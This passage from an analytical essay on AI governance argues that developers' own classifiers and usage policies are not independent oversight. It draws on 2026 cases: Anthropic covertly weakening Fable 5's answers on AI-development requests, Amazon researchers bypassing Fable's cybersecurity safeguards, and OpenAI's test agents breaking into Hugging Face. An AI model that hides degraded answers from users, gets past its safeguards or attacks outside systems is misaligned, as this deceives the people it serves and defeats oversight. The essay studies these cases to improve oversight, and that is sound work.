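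These reviewers have a lot of freedom to publish, including criticism of how Anthropic has treated them. But under version 3.0 they receive a report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, have approved it. The reviewers also judge Anthropic's overall case for safety, so they are not asked to decide how strict a classifier should be or whether Anthropic closed the right accounts.

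### The argument in four steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. Governance requires that whoever judges conduct is independent of whoever they judge.
2. Developers themselves write, tune, measure and waive usage policies, rate limits and classifiers.
3. Developers have interests that can conflict with strict enforcement.
4. So these controls, however good, are not governance.

This reconstruction of the argument combines claims from several sources. The first step draws on *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compared audits in fields ranging from accounting to nursing homes and concluded that independence is the key to third-party audits. The paper covers audits of algorithms in general, and an audit is only the checking part of governance, so it supports a somewhat narrower claim.

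The second step draws on Klyman's finding that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use. Raji and colleagues also complain that lawmakers have concentrated on internal audits, which companies commission, carry out, pay for and control.

They support the third step with cases from inside technology companies. Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

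The conclusion follows from the first two steps alone, since even a developer with pure motives wouldn't be independent of itself. The third step explains why this matters. If a developer's interests never conflicted with strict enforcement, letting it judge itself would do little harm. Someone could reject the first step by using the looser meaning of governance, but this would only change what the problem is called.

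### Whether independent judges do better

Raji and colleagues collected evidence that an auditor's relationship with the party being audited affects the result. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when the government distributed their pay from a common pool than when the firms they audited paid them. Car owners tend to stop using emissions testing stations that fail their cars, which gives the stations a reason to be lenient. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before.

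Access to information also affects audits. One study found that audits by the accounting firm PwC missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews in advance. Another found that patients at 205 English hospitals perceived the hospitals as cleaner during inspection periods. A provider that knows which accounts belong to testers could similarly take more care with those accounts.

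An outside auditor may not be independent of the company it audits. HireVue, which sells AI tools for hiring, commissioned an audit of its product, controlled what the auditor examined and handled the publicity. Readers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the results. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit like this may be no different in practice from an internal audit.

None of this evidence is about hosted models, and the randomised trial compared two ways of paying outside auditors, rather than comparing outside auditors with employees. But the explanation probably applies to a developer's own staff too, because an employee who depends on the company for a salary has at least as much reason to please it as an auditor who hopes for another contract.

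A critic of the first step can reply that outside bodies are often incompetent or captured by the industry they are supposed to oversee. Raji and colleagues give examples of this too. For years the US standards agency NIST tested face recognition systems without measuring how well they worked for different groups, so it missed that Asian and African American people could be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The US Food and Drug Administration relied largely on companies' own benchmarks, which used limited data, to assess medical devices with AI. Frequent contact with the companies they inspect makes food safety inspectors more expert but can also make bribery more likely.

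These failures have different causes. The Food and Drug Administration lacked independent information, so its case supports the first step. NIST didn't sell face recognition and had no obvious reason to protect the companies that did, but it still failed to ask an important question. An audit by an outside group, the Algorithmic Justice League, drew attention to the problem. Similarly, Microsoft learned from a newspaper how an Israeli military unit was using its cloud, after its own review had found nothing.

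A judgment must be independent for others to rely on it, but independence isn't enough. Outside review also works better when several parties can do it, since a single official judge may make the same mistake for years. An outside body with real authority can also cause a lot of disruption, as it did for Fable's users when the US government made Anthropic suspend the model in June.

### The hidden restriction in Fable 5

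When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it restricted the model's help with developing the most advanced language models, such as work on training infrastructure and AI chip design. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the original announcement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable's biology and cybersecurity safeguards openly passed requests to a weaker model, but under the AI development restrictions Fable itself would still answer, only less well.

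The blogger thezvi quotes more of the announcement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal calculations while it ran, or retraining a small part of it. It expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent no more requests than average, roughly a third of their requests would get weaker answers. The share would be smaller if they sent many more than average, as they probably did, but the restriction could still have seriously hindered some of them.

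Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. The company said its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and argued that the people most willing to break this rule were the ones it most needed to stop. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* reports that the company also cited the national security risk of foreign adversaries getting ahead of the US.

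These reasons may be sincere, but the restriction also protected Anthropic from competitors. Anthropic's system card uses the term "competitive use safeguards" in a heading. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* fairly points out that a company may legitimately refuse to help its rivals. But such a refusal is a business decision, and outsiders could not know how much competitive motives had influenced a measure that Anthropic presented as a safeguard.

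Many researchers were furious. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, as saying the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for advanced AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

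Anthropic gave in within about two days. It apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the switch would be visible. API customers would receive a reason when a request was refused.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it had hidden the restriction. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes longer. An invisible one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false positives. The explanation has some merit, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change. But users who don't know they got a worse answer can't complain about it, so Anthropic would also have heard about fewer of its mistakes.

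This case fits the second step well. Anthropic wrote the rule, built the tool that enforced it, estimated how many people it would affect and decided not to tell them. Before the launch, it interviewed its own models about the restriction, and it says it resolved the main concerns of Mythos 5, the version of the model without Fable's extra safeguards. This is an unusual form of consultation, but Anthropic also trains and runs those models.

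The critics had no authority over Anthropic, but they were free to publish their objections, and that was enough to make the company change course. However, they could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in a 319-page document. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely, but the company changed only the restriction's visibility. Anthropic has since removed the original description from the system card, although the changelog records that it made changes.

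The second step is slightly too strong, since outsiders do some of the measuring. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the robustness of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic says outside evaluators contribute to its launch decisions. Still, Anthropic brings in these evaluators itself and ran most of its evaluations in-house.

### Why developers still have to run the controls

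It would be impractical to take these controls out of providers' hands. Only the provider sees each exchange as it happens, and its classifiers have to score an answer while the model is still writing it, so an outside body couldn't approve every block. If it had to approve every update to a classifier, known jailbreaks would keep working during the review. Sending all conversations to another organisation would also give thieves another place to steal them from.

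This is a good reason for the provider to run the controls, but not for it to set the standard or grade the results. An outside body could test a classifier with requests the provider hasn't seen, or review a sample of last month's bans, and neither task requires split-second decisions.

Banks already work under an arrangement like this. They monitor their customers' payments for signs of money laundering, partly because they can see the payments and other organisations mostly can't. But the law requires them to do it and to report suspicious transactions to the authorities. Government supervisors examine whether a bank's monitoring is adequate and can penalise the bank if it isn't. The bank's software is an engineering control that operates within a system of governance.

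The comparison shows that a control can be part of governance even if the company runs it. It also shows that a provider's controls lack supervision if nobody has the power to inspect them and demand improvements. New audit laws, and evaluators who work inside AI companies, may provide some of that supervision.

Supervising AI providers would be harder in some ways than supervising banks. A payment has an amount, a sender and a recipient, while the danger of a conversation depends on what the words mean and what the user intends to do. A provider that had to report suspicious users would also pass on their private thoughts, which are usually more sensitive than a list of payments. Supervision also doesn't guarantee that the controls work, since supervised banks still miss a lot of money laundering.

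### What strictness costs a developer

The third step is only that a developer's interests *can* conflict with strict enforcement. Anthropic admits this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it writes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

Competition also led Anthropic to weaken an important promise. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy specified the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability. Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it didn't have them. It removed this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

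Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

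The company was open about its reasons. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

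That argument may be correct, since a pause by one company could make everyone less safe if it merely lets a more reckless company take the lead. But Anthropic would have lost money by pausing, so it had a financial interest in finding the argument convincing. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each consideration influenced the decision, and the people who made it may not know either.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of bad faith. But it also means that nobody outside Anthropic could have held it to the promise, and the power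 to compel is part of what distinguishes governance from good intentions.

The change doesn't show that Anthropic relaxed any filter. In the same version of the policy, the company promised to keep classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers.

Anthropic has also chosen the strict option when doing so hurt or threatened its business. It risked its Pentagon contract rather than drop two restrictions on military use. Its 30-day storage requirement also put off some businesses. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft's employees couldn't find the model in the menu of their internal version of GitHub Copilot, a coding tool, but gives no figure for the lost revenue. Anthropic will evidently accept some commercial losses for the sake of safety, but it later relaxed the storage requirement, which shows that customers' objections can also weaken a rule.

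### How far liability and reputation help

Developers have selfish reasons to be careful too. If a model helps someone cause a disaster, its developer may face lawsuits, lose customers and provoke new laws. How well these pressures work depends on how much of each consequence falls on the developer.

Blocking a request involves the same trade-off as reporting a user to the police. If q is the chance that the request is harmful, H the damage from answering a harmful one and C the cost of blocking a harmless one, society benefits on average from a block if

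q × H > (1 − q) × C

The developer bears only a share s of the damage and a share r of the cost of wrong blocks. For the developer, blocking is worthwhile if

q × s × H > (1 − q) × r × C

The developer therefore starts blocking when the odds of harm are r / s times the odds at which society would want it to. As an invented example, suppose the damage is $2 million and a wrong block costs $2, so that society would want to block any request with odds of harm above one in a million. If the developer bears half the cost of wrong blocks but expects to pay for only 5 per cent of the damage, it will wait until the odds exceed one in 100,000. The formula also implies that a developer that bears the same share of both costs will choose the right threshold, even if that share is small.

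For catastrophes, s is likely to be low because victims may never trace the harm back to a chatbot, and no company can pay out more than it owns. Liability is therefore a better safeguard against common fraud than against a biological weapon that kills millions.

The conflict can also make a developer too strict. A scandal may harm it badly, while it loses little by blocking a biologist whose research would have benefited others. Fable's broad blocks on biology at launch fit this account, though they also fit the company's explanation that the classifiers needed more work. An independent judge might sometimes tell a developer to block less.

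Reputational pressure worked quickly in the case of the hidden restriction, but it depends on publicity, because people cannot punish a company for lowering a threshold if they don't know it did.

### Controls that watch only the customers

Usage policies, rate limits and classifiers apply mainly to what customers do. The developer writes the rules, looks for breaches and can close an account. It is usually independent of the customers it judges, unless one is so large that the developer can't afford to lose it. So the controls come close to being governance of customers, even in the strict sense. The fourth step needs a small correction, because the argument can show only that these controls are not governance *of the developer*.

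In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was responsible, rather than any customer, but Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried out the attack until four days later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

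Better monitoring of customers' accounts wouldn't have helped, because a developer doesn't need a customer account to use its own model. To govern this kind of conduct, someone would have to set rules for how developers test dangerous abilities, require them to report accidents, and have the power to enforce both. A developer's usage policy does none of this, even if it strictly limits what everyone else can do.

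### Two providers with the same classifier

Two hypothetical providers, A and B, run identical classifiers with identical thresholds. A chose its own threshold, while an outside body set B's. The same disguised request gets past both classifiers, and both models give the same help with a weapon.

Having someone else approve a provider's filter doesn't by itself make the filter catch more. An engineer who tested two otherwise identical classifiers, only one of them approved by an outside party, would find no difference between them, and victims would be no better off with the approved one.

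A then investigates itself, decides whether its threshold was reasonable and chooses what to publish. If the outside body has all five parts of independence, it can examine B's records, publish its findings and order B to use a stricter threshold. It can also apply what it learns to every other provider it oversees.

An outside reviewer might conclude that a filter's threshold was right, because any workable filter will miss something. A developer might reach the same conclusion about its own threshold and be just as correct, but people would have good reason to suspect it of making excuses.

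A and B also differ before the failure, because A can quietly become less strict if customers complain about false positives, while B has to persuade someone who doesn't lose money when customers leave.

B's arrangement has disadvantages too. B can defend itself by saying it met the official standard, which may weaken the victims' claims and give B less reason to do better than the standard requires. If B needs permission for every change, it will also react more slowly to new jailbreaks. The outside body can mostly avoid this delay by setting a minimum standard and letting B adopt stricter controls without permission.

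The body also has to choose carefully what its rules specify. Suppose it requires B to block anything that its classifier scores above 50 per cent. B then retrains the classifier to reduce false positives, which lowers every score. An exchange that used to score 62 per cent now scores 38 per cent, so it gets through without B breaking the rule. A better rule would limit the share of harmful requests that B may miss in a test it hasn't seen beforehand.

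### What a developer can prove about itself

A developer's controls can work even if nobody required them. An extreme version of the argument, that these controls are worthless because they aren't governance, therefore doesn't hold. Anthropic's classifiers stopped most jailbreaks in the company's own tests, and outsiders who attacked them for thousands of hours had limited success.

The version that survives is that a developer's controls can't certify themselves. Suppose an outsider initially thinks that a safeguard is as likely to be adequate as not. The company would always report that an adequate safeguard works, but it would also say this about an inadequate one 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because it chose easy tests. After a favourable report, the chance that the safeguard is adequate is

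1 / (1 + 0.8) = 56 per cent

That is barely better than before. If an independent tester would wrongly approve an inadequate safeguard only 20 per cent of the time, its approval would raise the chance that the safeguard is adequate to 83 per cent. The difference comes entirely from how often each would approve an inadequate safeguard, so approval from an outside tester as lenient as the company is no better evidence than the company's own.

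When a company reports on itself, bad news is much more informative than good news, because the company has little reason to invent it. Anthropic's admission that participants found a universal jailbreak within a week therefore deserves more trust than its figures on the next version's improvement.

Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Under the same policy, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about its own models, though in some cases its board and the trust must also approve.

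## Outside checks on providers' safeguards

In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's judgement of its own safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before the launch. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

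### How Fable 5 went offline and came back

Within about two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

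Officials had spent much of that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report summarised in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls and argued that the officials had misunderstood the problem. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a classifier to block what Amazon had found. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, evaluated both the old and new safeguards. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

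Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the old and new safeguards were both "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards the government had just treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's summary. In his public statement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026).

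### How serious the finding was

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable they couldn't have got elsewhere. In its own tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the demonstration. Anthropic also said the finding involved only requests within its safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless.

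Some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, appears to be the only independent expert to have read Amazon's report. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi quotes her explanation that the researchers used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted. She concluded that the result should never have led to export controls. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

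However, a test that every model passes can't show how much better the best one is. Anthropic's comparison shows that the tasks in Amazon's report were easy, but the government could still reasonably worry that the same bypass would work on harder tasks, where Fable is better than other models. Addressing that worry would take tests on difficult vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set the Mythos-class models apart, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to check.

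### The government's reasons

Two news agencies saw copies of Lutnick's order and described it differently. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that he acted because officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws about civilian technology that military intelligence users might exploit. Lutnick apparently named a kind of danger without explaining why Fable posed it. Anthropic says the letter lacked specific details of the concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass, but the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of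 the order.

The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust* carries a *Washington Post* account of another, older grievance among officials. Unnamed officials say they had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, but later learned that about 50 more had received it, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of having ties to China. They say Anthropic took days to name the additional recipients. A person close to Anthropic denies that it withheld a partner's name and says it quickly revoked the Korean firm's access.

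This helps explain the decision. Better classifiers can't fix the mistake of giving a dangerous model to the wrong customer, and officials who had lost trust in Anthropic had less reason to accept its assurances about Amazon's finding. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concerns about Fable.

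Another official complained that Anthropic hadn't complied with a voluntary testing scheme. President Trump had signed the order creating the scheme on 2 June, and it gave officials 60 days to work out which models needed extra scrutiny. Fable came out a week after the order, so the process didn't exist yet. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

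The government's legal authority was doubtful too. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the department control exports of emerging technologies. One export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Experts also said export rules don't cover remote access to a hosted model. Anthropic complied anyway, so no court decided the question.

### Amazon's interests

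Amazon had conflicting interests in the outcome. It is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Claude through its cloud, but it also develops AI models that compete with Claude. A ban on Fable would reduce Amazon's cloud sales and the value of its investment, but might help its own models.

It therefore had financial reasons both to report the problem and not to, and the reasons not to were probably stronger. A negative report from an investor therefore deserves some weight. Nolan's sources add that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the most capable models, including those from other companies. Even so, a competitor that can speak privately with cabinet members is a poor substitute for an inspector.

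News reports differ on whom Amazon told first. Nolan reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. The Miami Herald reports that Amazon went to the government before informing Anthropic, and calls this a conflict of interest. Hindustan Times, citing Politico, reports that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback, which is hard to reconcile with a chance remark on an unrelated call.

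Whether Amazon told Anthropic or the government first matters because security researchers normally report a flaw to the product's maker first and allow time for a fix. If Amazon did this and Jassy then answered officials' questions, it acted much as a good researcher would. If it went to the government first, Anthropic lost the chance to fix the classifier before officials had to decide whether to trust it.

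### Independence without a procedure

The government had much of the independence that Anthropic's own reviewers lack. Anthropic didn't choose or pay it, and the government had the authority to stop the model. But it had spent months fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of Claude, so its independence didn't guarantee that it would judge the company impartially.

The government also had no published standard for how serious a bypass must be before a model has to come off the market. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, compared the order to giving Fable "the death penalty" for a speeding ticket. Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond and no prescribed way to appeal to someone who hadn't taken part in the decision. An official told the *Post* that the administration did not intend to act against other AI companies' products, although Anthropic's tests suggested that some of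 them could do the same things.

Officials might reply that an emergency leaves no time for hearings. Even thezvi, who thinks Amazon hadn't found a real jailbreak, believes the White House must be able to demand a withdrawal and should get some deference when it claims an emergency. He also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked. If Amazon had found a way to get Fable to attack power grids, a week of deliberation could have been disastrous.

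But a law could let officials act quickly and still require them to follow a procedure. For example, it could let them suspend a model for three days on limited evidence, then require them to show the company that evidence and meet a higher standard to extend the suspension. Mistaken suspensions would still happen, but they would usually end sooner than this one, which lasted 19 days.

Both Anthropic and its critics wanted something like this. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, notes that Amodei had called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties two days before the order. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. The newsletter article *Fable’s Return and Fallout* is more sceptical of government approval, because it could leave a few companies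 with the only permitted models, but it also asks for predictable rules if governments do intervene. (Andrew Ng, who is behind the newsletter, sits on Amazon's board, as the article discloses.)

Amazon took only days to find a bypass that Anthropic hadn't reported after thousands of hours of pre-release testing, some of it by the government that later banned the model. The earlier testers were mainly looking for a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic had warned that narrow ones would turn up. A new group of testers with different habits will often find something the last group missed, which is a good reason to let many outsiders test a safeguard.

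### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to discuss how serious Amazon's finding was. On 30 June Anthropic announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its programme giving selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. Anthropic published an early draft in July. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include those companies and OpenAI, released its own version for comment.

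The Forum's version gives each successful jailbreak four scores from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the lowest and highest scores roughly as follows:

| Criterion | A score of zero | A score of three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
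| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The final rating adds them up, but capability gain also sets upper and lower limits on the result. A widely known, easy-to-use jailbreak isn't rated as serious if it gives an attacker nothing new.

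Anthropic's July draft works in much the same way, with five levels from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor who gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain stops there and rates it CJS-0. Otherwise the four scores set a minimum level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. For example, a narrow and unreliable jailbreak might deserve a higher rating if it revealed a critical flaw in software that millions of people use.

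If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's finding would be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same things. The government might have rejected that rating, but it would have had to name something Fable had done that other models couldn't. That claim would be much easier to test than a general fear of foreign armies, so the scale could have made the argument in June more productive.

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

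This is sensible when considering one attacker choosing among tools, but it creates a problem for the industry. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models with the same weakness. A jailbreak of any one model gives the attacker nothing he couldn't get from the other four, so each company can rate its own failure as minor. The attacker would lose something important if all five fixed the weakness, but the score gives no company a reason to go first. A weakly protected model can therefore lower the measured severity of its competitors' failures. The Forum partly recognises this danger and warns that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak can be ignored.

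The scale also covers only cybersecurity, and the four criteria don't determine what rating justifies withdrawing a model or who should do the rating. If the provider rates jailbreaks of its own model, it has an incentive to conclude that other tools can already do what the jailbroken model does.

Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accuses Anthropic of trying to write rules for the whole industry, although it agrees that Amazon's finding was minor at most. Tom's Hardware finds the Forum's version of the scale "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's, but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. The companies know more about jailbreaks than almost anyone else, and a draft open to criticism is better than no scale. Tom's Hardware reports that the comment period runs until 21 December 2026 and that the Forum advises against relying on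 the scale before then. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will also test it on different jailbreaks. A government could adopt the finished scale and set the thresholds itself.

### Government testers and the EU

Government testers in Britain and the US, and EU officials, can examine providers' safeguards without waiting for a crisis. Private groups also test models and publish what they find. Their powers differ a great deal:

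| Who checks | Who appoints them | Who pays | What they can inspect | Power to stop a model | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | British government | Models and safeguards, by agreement with the company | None | Some results |
| CAISI | US Commerce Department | US government | Models and safeguards, by agreement with the company | None of its own | Some results |
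| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU | Documents, the model and, if needed, its source code | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No general duty to publish findings |
| Private testers such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan | Themselves | Their own organisations | The model's answers to test requests | None | Scores for named models |

The British and American bodies test misuse safeguards as well as the model's abilities, as they did with Fable. Both tests are necessary because the public is reasonably safe from a model that can help build a weapon if safeguards reliably stop it from doing so, while effective safeguards matter little if the model can't do anything dangerous.

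These arrangements depend heavily on the companies' cooperation. After the suspension, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to share new safeguards for independent testing when someone finds a significant jailbreak. It will lend engineers and a large amount of computing power to the government for this work. That should improve the tests, but the testers will rely partly on resources that the company can reduce if it dislikes the results.

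CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the ban, helped to assess whether the repair was good enough and then approved Fable's return. It was independent of Anthropic but not of the officials who had made the earlier decision and might be embarrassed by its results.

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents and evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

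The Act also contains much of the procedure that was missing in Washington. When the Commission requests access to a model, it has to state its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. Before the Commission orders a company to act, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue in which the company can offer to fix the problem. Companies know the rules in advance and can challenge a fine in court, although this doesn't guarantee good decisions.

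These powers cover safeguards against misuse, but mainly for catastrophic harms. The makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply, lists four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and large-scale harmful manipulation. It includes input and output filters among the possible safeguards. An official could therefore ask how well a classifier blocks requests about nerve gas. The rules are much less useful to a small firm that a provider has wrongly banned, or to victims of a dating scam.

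### Illinois and California

American states have mostly looked to private auditors instead. The Illinois measure SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Regular audits are better than relying on an investor to alert the Treasury, but classifiers can change between annual audits. Anthropic replaced Fable's cybersecurity classifier within a month of launch and its biology classifier in August, so an auditor who arrived in December would have found different safeguards from those in place in June. The auditor would need old versions of the classifiers and records of every threshold change, as well as a test of the current system.

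The standard an auditor uses to judge safeguards matters just as much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that new laws increasingly rely on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. They assessed the commitments in 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, a company that promised little will pass more easily than one that promised a lot. For example, once Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, such an auditor could no longer find the company in breach of it.

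California's SB 813, as its sponsor proposed it in 2025, offered AI developers legal protection in return for submitting to inspection. The state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer would have a better defence if someone sued it over an injury. But if developers can choose among competing certifiers, the most lenient one may attract the most business, as lenient emissions testing stations do. To prevent this, the attorney general would have to be willing to remove lenient certifiers.

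The 2025 text of a second California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Combined with a law that requires audits, a register could make it easier for the public to discover that an auditor had approved several safeguards that later failed. The register itself wouldn't test any safeguard, including a company's filters and its decisions about accounts.

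### The White House accord and evaluators inside companies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure but no fine. An auditor could examine misuse safeguards as part of a company's internal controls, but the accord gives the public no way to require this.

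Anthropic had gone further on its own earlier that month. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Amodei had committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same.

Resident evaluators could find out how many flagged accounts reviewers left open, or whether managers rejected a stricter threshold because customers would complain. An occasional tester with an ordinary account can measure how often a classifier blocks dangerous requests, but can't see those decisions. In OpenAI's handling of Jesse Van Rootselaar, the filter worked and the failure came afterwards. A resident evaluator who could read the file might have noticed that the standard for calling the police was too narrow. Evaluators would need access to account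 records and enforcement decisions, and privacy rules strict enough to protect the users they read about.

The evaluators would also need job security, because someone who depends on the company for office access and contract renewal may hesitate to publish damaging findings. Daily contact with the company could also make them lenient, like the inspectors in Raji and colleagues' review. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would letting an outside body choose and pay them.

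*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal rules, would make such inspectors part of a compulsory system. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. They might find this difficult because a model's danger is less stable than that of a stored quantity of uranium. It changes whenever the maker improves the model or its safeguards fail.

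### Tests that anyone can read

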